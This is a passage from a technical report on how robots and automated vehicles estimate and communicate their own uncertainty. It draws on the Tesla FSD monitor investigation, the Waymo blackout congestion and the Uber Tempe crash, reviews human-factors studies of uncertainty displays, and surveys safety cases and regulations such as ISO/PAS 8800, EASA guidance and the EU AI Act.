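Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. It apparently would not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In a second document with the same title, which opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated monitor and listed six more recent incidents to examine.

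The crash records also have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter from a separate audit, mentions numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. Electrek (2026) reported that in another investigation, into traffic violations, Tesla had 8,313 records to review by hand and could get through about 300 a day. At that rate the review would take about four weeks, so a company that relied on such reviews to monitor its fleet would learn of a problem late.

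NHTSA's July letter also concerns false alarms. The agency asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether changes meant to reduce needless braking had led the system to miss more cases where braking was needed. A quieter alert or a higher threshold bothers drivers less, but either can cause a driver to miss a real danger. NHTSA's questions suggest that a confidence value triggers the alerts, but they do not show how Tesla calculates it.

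The agency also requested the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers that the document shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. If the inference is right, a second type of sensor might have helped more in these crashes than a better warning.

There was no sign of an outcome by early December 2026. The latest step in the public file is NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), from August, which gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those about individual crashes and alert thresholds. Since then, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) has described two cases in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three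 more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes involving FSD or Autopilot, another Tesla driver-assistance system. The public federal records are redacted, and Tesla withheld the reasons the two stationary cars had stopped, so these reports do not establish whether impaired cameras or late warnings played any part.

In April 2026, NHTSA closed a smaller Tesla case about a feature for moving the car remotely. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) notes that some of Tesla's fixes dealt with snow or condensation on the cameras. According to Electrek, Tesla sent six updates to the affected cars. NHTSA said it closed the case because the incidents were few and of low severity, and added that this was not a finding that no defect exists. The regulator could at least establish which cars had the fixes,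 which it could not do for the FSD monitor in March.

### Too many requests at once: Waymo

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

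City officials described much more serious effects at a hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Fortune had reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so the 1,500 may count stops rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

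Each request may have been sensible on its own, but one power cut made many cars send requests at the same time, as the snowstorm did in the earlier staffing example. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem, however many junctions the tests included. Engineers would have to simulate the whole fleet and its operators together, with one cause affecting every car.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system to prioritize urgent problems. Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but any mistakes that the agents used to catch may now go uncorrected. Outsiders can't weigh these effects without knowing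 how often agents had corrected the cars, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems. The company paused it on Saturday evening. A limit on waiting times could have triggered the pause earlier. For instance, Waymo could have refused new passengers once the typical wait passed one minute. Even then, clearing the streets would have taken time, because every car needs somewhere to park. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

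In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith asks what a car does while it waits for an agent to reply. A slow reply is only an inconvenience if the car keeps moving safely or gets out of the way, but if it pauses in a live lane, road safety depends on how fast the agent replies. Smith also speculates that poor queue management made the delays worse than a staff shortage would explain. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who answered the second car in a line might achieve nothing until someone freed the first.

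Smith wants Waymo to explain such incidents much more fully. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many operators it had for each car, or when it would increase their capacity. It is also unclear from Waymo's account whether the requests came from an uncertainty estimate or from a fixed rule about dark signals.

### Doubt that did not slow the car: Uber

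In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s), and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

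| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

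Whenever the software changed the object's classification, it stopped using the object's past positions. It then could not work out which way the object was moving, so it usually treated it as stationary. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers almost 8 m in 5.6 seconds. Yet the software did not predict that the pedestrian would be in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact.

The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty detectable without an ensemble or dropout, but the car did not brake in response. It had room to stop, since it was about 48 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking from its speed at 7 m/s² takes about 28 m, plus some distance while the braking builds up.

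Passing on probabilities instead of a single best guess, as McAllister and colleagues propose, might not have been enough to prevent this crash. The early predictions were of a stationary object and of one moving along the next lane. Neither crosses the car's path, so a planner that averaged them would not have predicted a crossing. The software needed to keep the woman's past positions when her label changed, or to slow down for an object it could not classify. Engineers might have found the fault before the crash if they had counted label changes during ordinary test drives.

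The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could cause needless hard braking. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the test driver time to take over. When the delay ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the fatal collision and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

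Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and removed the delay. In the company's simulation of the same crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation shows that the changes fixed this case, but not how the car would handle others. The converted car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, but the simulations suggest that an independent braking system could have saved the pedestrian even if Uber's uncertainty estimates were no better.

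## Telling operators and passengers how certain the system is

Showing people how uncertain a system is may help them supervise it better. In the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the test driver might have looked up if the car had signaled that its software kept reclassifying the object ahead. Another argument is that people will be more willing to use a neural network if they can see how much to trust it. These aims can conflict, because a driver who learns how often a car may fail could supervise it well but like it less.

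### Trust and reliance

Trust is the confidence people say they have in a system, such as a rating of 80%, while reliance is how they act, such as looking away from the road. **Appropriate reliance** means depending on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019) reviews evidence that trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and time pressure. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel, and too little leads people to leave a good system switched off.

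Suppose a car handles 90 of 100 situations correctly. Two drivers might both say they trust it 90% but intervene differently. One never takes over and so makes 10 wrong decisions, all of them dangerous. The other takes over 20 times and catches eight of the car's 10 errors. This driver makes 14 wrong decisions, of which 12 are needless takeovers and only two are dangerous.

A display therefore does not succeed just by raising trust. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that higher trust in the automation was associated with less attention to monitoring it. A display that raises trust could make a car more dangerous if its uncertainty estimate misses failures.

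### Better takeovers, higher or lower trust

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol for uncertainty in a driving simulator. Drivers worked on other tasks while the automation helped to drive. For one group, a cartoon face with a questioning look appeared on the dashboard three seconds before an uncertain situation. When the automation failed, the shortest *time to collision* (how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if it kept its speed) averaged 1.1 seconds longer for drivers who had the symbol. They also trusted and accepted the automation more.

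In the same year, Helldin and colleagues found the opposite effect on trust. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, describes their display as a continuous seven-level indicator that fell as visibility outside the car got worse. Drivers with the display took over significantly faster than those without it, but trusted the automation less. They also did more of their other task, which suggests they watched the road less. Beller's drivers did not do the same. Hopkins suggests this may be because their car controlled only its speed and distance, not the steering, and because their symbol gave only three seconds' notice.

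Both results on trust could be improvements, because a display should lower trust that is too high and raise trust that is too low. The direction of the change should therefore depend on how much drivers trusted the system beforehand. Researchers have to measure trust at several levels of system reliability to see whether it has become more accurate.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested an uncertainty display with 34 drivers. A simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph through varying fog while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. In one condition, the dashboard showed a beating heart and its rate, which ranged from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The control condition had no such display. At the end of the 20-minute drive, the car prompted the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a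 stopped vehicle.

| Measure | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Time until the driver acted | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Stated trust | Did not vary with the fog | Fell as the fog thickened |

The difference in how long drivers took to act was not statistically significant. The benefit seems to have come from what they did next, since drivers with the display swerved less sharply and kept further from danger. They had also answered more questions correctly about the surrounding traffic when the simulation paused midway. In clear conditions they trusted the car no more than the control group did, so the display made trust more accurate without raising it overall.

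The display in this experiment was never wrong, because Kunze and colleagues calculated the heart rate it showed directly from the simulated visibility. The rate stood at its maximum for the 40 seconds before the only takeover. A neural network's uncertainty estimate might have stayed low until the car hit something, or risen in harmless fog on every journey. The experiment shows how much a good signal can help, but not how drivers would respond to the errors that real estimators make.

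### Numbers, warnings and changes in behaviour

A continuous display can draw the driver's eyes away from the road. In Kunze and colleagues' study, drivers spent about 12% of the time before the takeover request looking at the heartbeat display. They reported more effort than the control group and completed fewer of the tablet tasks, even when the display showed the lowest uncertainty. Several disliked having to check it constantly for changes. Hopkins describes a similar problem with a traffic-jam assistant that switched off above 50 km/h. Drivers who knew the limit watched the speedometer, but they took over no better because they had to look down to see it.

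A takeover request warns drivers that they must resume control, so they don't have to keep checking a display. Combining light and sound gets a faster response than vibration alone. But the request may startle someone absorbed in another task, who then needs time to understand what is happening. Hopkins compared a request given six seconds before a failure with a continuous reliability display, and both helped compared with no display. When drivers could see a reason for the failure ahead, such as an intersection, they appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the continuous display.

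Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, showed 60 people simulated drives online, some with a preparatory alert before the takeover request. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat study.) Participants felt better prepared with the alert and better understood why they had to take over, but it made switching from a distracting task only modestly easier. These are ratings from an online study, so they are weaker evidence of safer driving than times to collision.

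Extra detail can hinder users as well as help them. In an experiment that Hopkins reviews, drivers preferred a head-up display with six separate indicators to a simpler one, but spent significantly more time looking at it instead of the road. A review by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group found that some information about an autonomous system's workings seemed to improve operators' performance, while too much could reduce it. However, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis, tested 34 ship navigators who supervised automatic collision avoidance and found that showing the system's reasoning affected their awareness and performance but not their mental workload.

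Kunze addressed the problem of glances with a display that people can notice without looking directly at it. In a simulator, it took less effort to monitor than the heartbeat and kept the benefits for driving and trust.

A change in the robot's behaviour can also alert a person who is looking elsewhere. A passenger feels the car slow down, and an operator notices when an arm stops to ask a question, as Yuan and colleagues' arm did. The change can itself reduce the danger, although the person may not know the reason for it. None of these experiments compared a change in behaviour with a display that conveyed the same uncertainty.

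### Alarm fatigue

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false, and people then tend to ignore the real ones too. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. High-risk systems are especially prone to it because their designers set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything.

If a monitor catches 95% of failures and the driver acts on 90% of those alarms, together they handle about 86% of failures. If repeated false alarms reduce the driver's response rate to 50%, they handle only about 48%. A higher alarm threshold that caught only 80% of failures but kept the driver responding 90% of the time would raise this to 72%. The threshold that gives the best results for the monitor alone may therefore not be the best when the driver's response is included.

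Missed failures damage trust differently from false alarms. Kunze reviews an experiment in which people watched eight gauges, each with an automated aid. Seven aids were perfect, and the other was right 70% of the time. False alarms from the poor aid made people less inclined to act on alarms, while missed failures made them less inclined to assume all was well when it gave no alarm. Some of this distrust also spread to the perfect aids.

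In a car, a lane detector with a bad uncertainty estimate might lead the driver to ignore good warnings about pedestrians. Showing the reliability of each function separately could help, since people who were told how reliable each aid was found it easier to treat the aids differently. But when Kunze tested displays with this detail in a simulator, workload was the main concern.

Takeover requests also carry the opposite risk. Hopkins cites evidence that adding them raises drivers' trust, and warns that people may come to depend on a request before every failure. This dependence makes a failure without a request more dangerous than it would be in a car with no warnings.

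### An operator and a flying robot arm

In Lee's study, the uncertainty came from a real estimator and changed how the robot moved. The robot is an arm on a platform that hangs from a cable and steadies itself with propellers. An operator wears a headset that shows a 3D model of the scene and moves a second, ground-based arm that transmits forces back to the hand. A neural network locates the target, and the software uses that location to generate forces that guide the operator towards it.

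Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, combine the operator's command $F_h$ and the guidance $F_a$ as

$$F = \alpha F_h + (1-\alpha)F_a, \qquad \alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) > \beta \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the estimated position and orientation, and $\beta$ is the highest value expected in normal conditions. If the operator pushes right with 2 newtons and the guidance pulls left with 4, the arm receives 1 newton to the left. Once the variance exceeds the threshold, the guidance disappears and the arm receives the operator's 2 newtons to the right. The headset displays the uncertainty and the current division of control, and the operator can change the division with a foot pedal. (Lee's thesis prints 0 in place of ½, which would leave out the operator's command altogether.)

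Fifteen people with little or no experience of such systems tried to grasp an industrial valve without a direct view of the robot. The first three rows of the table come from runs with working perception, and the last two come from runs with a simulated perception failure. A run counted as failed after 500 seconds or if someone decided to stop it.

| System | Success | Mean time | Workload (lower is better) | Usability (out of 100) |
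|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only, no force feedback | 87% | 160 s | 11.6 | 51 |
| Force feedback and headset, no guidance | 93% | 149 s | 11.7 | 53 |
| Full system | 100% | 62 s | 7.4 | 71 |
| Failure, guidance stays on | 40% | 335 s | 14.2 | 36 |
| Failure, full system | 100% | 78 s | 8.3 | 66 |

When perception worked, most of the improvement came from the guidance, which depends on the neural network. The headset and force feedback alone changed the workload and usability scores very little. When perception failed, there were 15 successes with the ability to withdraw the guidance and six without it. This is good evidence that a robot can use a fallible network more safely if it can detect a failure and hand back control.

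The experiment is weaker evidence that the uncertainty estimate was necessary. The version without the estimate could not turn off the guidance at all, and nobody tested a version with only a manual off switch. An operator who felt the arm shaking might have quickly pressed a pedal. The failures also differed, because the researchers shook the simpler version's guidance by 0.1 m ten times a second, to protect the hardware, but gave the full system a corrupted 3D scan. Practice may have helped too, since operators took only about half as long using the full system with failed perception as they did using manual control with the same displays.

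Lee measured workload and usability but not trust. Most participants agreed strongly that the force feedback and headset made them more aware of the robot's confidence, although two complained of too much information.

### Passengers, pedestrians and the acceptance claim

Almost all of these findings come from studies of people who could take control. A passenger in a robotaxi usually cannot, so a warning may worry them without giving them any way to respond. Passengers rely on the system mainly by choosing to get in.

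Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) came closer to a passenger's experience by having fifty people watch videos of real commutes, morning and evening for three days. Graphics showed the uncertainty in the car's detection of vehicles and pedestrians and in its predictions of pedestrians' intentions. The team measured trust, perceived safety and mental workload. Repeated viewing can show changes over time that a single session would miss, but viewers risk nothing and don't have to decide whether to ride.

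*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) put 26 people in virtual reality at a crossing without traffic lights, where an approaching car displayed its confidence in its decision to yield. They preferred an explicit display and viewed the car more positively when it showed higher confidence. This gives a company that wants public approval a reason to overstate the car's confidence, which could lead a pedestrian to step in front of a car that does not stop.

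The experiments only partly support the acceptance claim. Beller and colleagues' symbol raised acceptance, and Lee's operators found the full system easier to use, but Helldin and colleagues' display lowered trust. These are all ratings by people who had already agreed to take part. The strong form of the claim requires that people would refuse a system that lacked an uncertainty estimate, and none of the ratings shows this. Tesla's FSD is some evidence against the strong form, because many drivers have been willing to use FSD even though the public record does not show whether or how it estimates uncertainty.

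Use over months on real roads remains largely untested. Lee's team demonstrated its flying arm for five days at an industrial fair, but did not test it there with ordinary operators. In the study by Kunze and colleagues, drivers met a failure within 20 minutes, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistically often. They doubt that people would keep checking the display over long periods, particularly if the car was driving safely.

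## Presenting the evidence to regulators and certifiers

A certifier usually has to judge a robot from documents, without the experience operators gain by working with it. The main document is often a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole robot, such as "this delivery robot poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on these streets". Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with tests, analysis or operating records. They also state their assumptions, because tests in clear daylight don't support a claim about fog.

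An uncertainty estimate can enter a safety case in several places:

- **As a property of the network.** The team claims that the detector's confidence matches its accuracy in each operating condition. This matters if a planner uses the number to set a speed or a distance.
- **As part of a runtime monitor.** The team claims that the robot detects most of the network's dangerous errors and responds in time. The evidence is the share of errors caught, the timing of the alarms and the success of the response.
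- **As evidence about test results.** The team claims, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Engineers can calculate this limit even for a network that reports no uncertainty at all.

A regulator can therefore insist on statistical confidence in the test results without requiring an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

### One claim about an obstacle detector

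Hawkins (2025) builds such an argument for a car's stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The same steps work for a delivery robot that detects people with a camera.

The hazard analysis includes a collision with a person standing in the robot's path. The robot travels at 7 m/s, processes 10 images a second, and brakes once it detects a person in three of five consecutive images. If it starts checking 15 m from the person, it is 11.5 m away after five images, which take half a second, and it needs 8.2 m to stop. The engineers require it to detect the person within those five images in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters, in daylight and with visibility of at least 100 m.

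They then need a requirement for the network. Hawkins requires correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 m. Suppose the robot's network has to detect people in 96% of images. If its misses are independent, it will detect a person in fewer than three of five images about 0.06% of the time, which is within the limit. But if it misses the same 4% of people in every image, perhaps because of their dark clothes, it still meets the 96% requirement and fails 40 times as often as the limit allows. Hawkins's requirement has a similar problem, since a detector could meet it while missing one stop sign in 20 in every frame. The safety case should therefore measure failures per encounter as well as per image.

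For the test evidence, Hawkins uses images prepared by people outside the development team. Some are synthetic, and some combine difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The measure is *mean average precision*, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects, reports false ones or places boxes badly. The chosen network achieved the required 0.9 until synthetic haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. This gives the engineers an operating limit, but a certifier would still need to know what visibility in metres corresponds to 0.5. The detector was for the UK, but the original images came from German roads and a different camera. Hawkins removes the irrelevant signs and compares the cameras, which reduces but does not eliminate the doubt about whether the results apply to the UK system.

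Hawkins's evidence includes no uncertainty estimates for individual detections, but an earlier processing stage in the design may reject images that are too dark or too noisy and trigger a safe state.

The table sets out the claim for the delivery robot.

| Step | What the team presents | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot hits a person in its path | The team may have overlooked another hazard |
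| Operating limits | Daylight, visibility of at least 100 m | The robot may not notice that visibility has fallen |
| Requirement | Detection in time in 999 of 1,000 encounters | Wet ground may lengthen the braking distance |
| Test evidence | About 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | The people in the tests may differ from those on the street |
| Runtime monitor | The robot slows down when uncertainty is high | The network may miss a person with high confidence |
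| Service records | Alarms, collisions and a labelled sample of other recordings | Rare misses may not appear in the sample |

Suppose the team wants to extend the claim to light fog, where the detector misses 1% of people. The robot can still meet the 0.1% limit if an uncertainty monitor catches nine of every ten misses and slows the robot in time. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of misses, the team needs to record 29 independent misses, and the monitor must catch them all. At a 1% miss rate, that takes about 2,900 encounters. Testing the detector and monitor together against the 0.1% limit takes about 3,000. So the monitor lets a weaker detector meet the requirement, but it hardly reduces the testing.

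### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, covers AI in the safety-related functions of road vehicles. According to its introduction, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for the development process or the product, because uses vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Developers instead create a "project-specific assurance argument", a safety case for the vehicle's AI elements.

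The specification is firmer about operating limits. As Hawkins summarises it, developers must tell the vehicle's engineers if the safety requirements are "only fulfilled for a limited part of the input space". The specification also requires pass and fail criteria for every test of an AI component. Its chapter on operation covers field data and periodic re-evaluation of the safety case.

Uncertainty receives less attention. One subclause concerns deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", but that heading by itself does not require an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The August 2024 draft from ISO lists "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models" among training measures, in an annex marked "informative", which means that it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

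ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions such as a broken processor, and ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. According to ISO, ISO 21448 applies where "proper situational awareness is essential to safety" and that awareness comes from sensors and algorithms. The standard therefore covers an obstacle detector, but not an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also centres on a safety case. Developers can choose how to show that their perception system is reliable enough, because the standard does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for road tests.

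### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. A central idea is *learning assurance*, evidence that a team took enough care in choosing its data and in training and testing its network.

EASA already applies its guidance to certification projects through *special conditions*, extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's consultation document *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* concerns one such condition and finds the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. It mentions the common criticism that these systems are unverifiable black boxes but treats the resulting risk as something to mitigate, so a black box is not automatically ineligible for approval.

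In a 2026 paper for heads of national aviation authorities, EASA says it expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", including robustness testing, performance monitoring and control over changes to the system. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, covers uncertainty in more detail. Its chapter on safety assessment has sections on "Uncertainty estimation and validation", out-of-distribution inputs and conventional tracking. One of its applications is a camera system that looks for other aircraft. The report explores how certification might work and is not a regulation.

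EASA published its first detailed rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents it as a set of specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months, with a second proposal to follow in 2026.

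### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. These figures describe the system as a whole, so a provider can supply them without an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

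The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, introduced the postponement and also changed how the Act applies to robots. The Act applies directly to products in Section A of its Annex I, but most of its requirements apply to products in Section B only through the rules for each sector. Cars and drones were already in Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment moved machinery there too, which excludes it from the Act's direct technical obligations. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls this the larger of the amendment's two changes to other laws. The maker of an industrial robot arm will therefore have to follow future machinery rules, and a team that prepares its evidence only from the text of the AI Act may prepare the wrong documents.

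### A specification for uncertainty estimates

ISO and its sister organisation IEC are planning a specification devoted to these estimates, ISO/IEC TS 25223. The British standards body published the proposal for comment as BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification*. It covers every stage of an AI system's life, from development to use, and has the following structure:

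| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Clause 3 | Terminology |
| Clause 4 | Important aspects of uncertainty quantification |
| Clause 5 | Selected applications |
| Clause 6 | Methods and their characteristics |
| Clause 7 | Guidance and requirements |
| Annexes A and B | Further explanations |
| Annex C | Example uses |

The proposal argues that the specification is needed because training data often cannot represent every situation a system will meet. It describes good uncertainty estimates as a way to improve runtime monitoring and as one building block of AI safety. It also notes that existing standards don't cover the subject in detail, and promises "objectively verifiable criteria". Common terminology would help certifiers because researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for many different quantities.

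The project seems to have moved slowly. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification* (2024), gives a registration date of 6 August 2024 and a stage of 20.00, where drafting begins. A 2026 copy of the entry still showed that stage. The German entry, DIN's *Information technology* (2024), assigns the project to a joint group on functional safety and AI, so safety engineers are involved. Even after publication, the requirements would apply to a company only if it chose to follow them or if a law or contract required it to.

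### Whether regulators should require an estimate

No authority discussed here appears to have a general requirement that applicants provide an uncertainty estimate for each prediction to gain approval. The rules and standards focus on test results, robustness, stated operating limits and monitoring in service. EASA could still require uncertainty estimates from a particular applicant through a special condition, and its new specifications may change the general position. In the United States, NHTSA asked Tesla for the confidence thresholds behind its camera warnings, but it did so while investigating crashes. Current rules therefore offer little support for the claim that institutions will not accept black-box networks without uncertainty estimates.

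There is still a reasonable case for a requirement. Aravantinos and Schlicht start from how safety engineers treat hardware and software failures. Hardware can fail at random, so engineers add diagnostics that detect faults during operation. Software normally gives the same result in the same situation, so they try to find and remove its faults beforehand. A neural network is software, but moving a pedestrian slightly in the image can change its output in ways engineers cannot predict. Its failures therefore look random to them, and diagnostics during operation make sense for the same reason they do for hardware.

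That argument supports a requirement to detect failures, and an uncertainty estimate is only one way to do this. Comparing the camera with radar, or rejecting dark images, may also work. Uncertainty estimates have an advantage where no second sensor is available, or where the image is sharp but unlike the training data. However, tests have found many estimates least reliable in this last case.

The main objection is that nobody can check the number attached to a single prediction. Aravantinos and Schlicht imagine two classifiers that both recognise a pedestrian but report uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3. Knowing that the pedestrian is there is not enough to determine which number is better. Drawing many samples from a network does not help, because the samples are not new observations of the street. People could label how unclear an object's edges are, which would provide a reference for data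 uncertainty but not for model uncertainty.

Engineers can check calibration over many predictions, but a regulator that required only calibration could approve a useless estimate, such as one that always reports the network's average accuracy. Accepting an uncertainty estimate in place of another safeguard could also make the robot less safe. Suppose a camera network misses 1% of people and an independent radar catches 90% of those misses, so 0.1% of people go undetected. A company then replaces the radar with an uncertainty monitor that also caught 90% of the misses in tests but catches only 50% on unfamiliar streets. On those streets, 0.5% of people go undetected, five times the figure in the safety case.

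Aravantinos and Schlicht advise counting the faults an alarm catches. A certifier could test that count, but only for the faults and conditions in the test set. A rule based on their approach would require companies to show how their robots detect and handle a network's dangerous errors, and to report measured rates of missed errors, false alarms and late responses. A company could use an uncertainty estimate, a second sensor or both, but would need the same kind of evidence for each.
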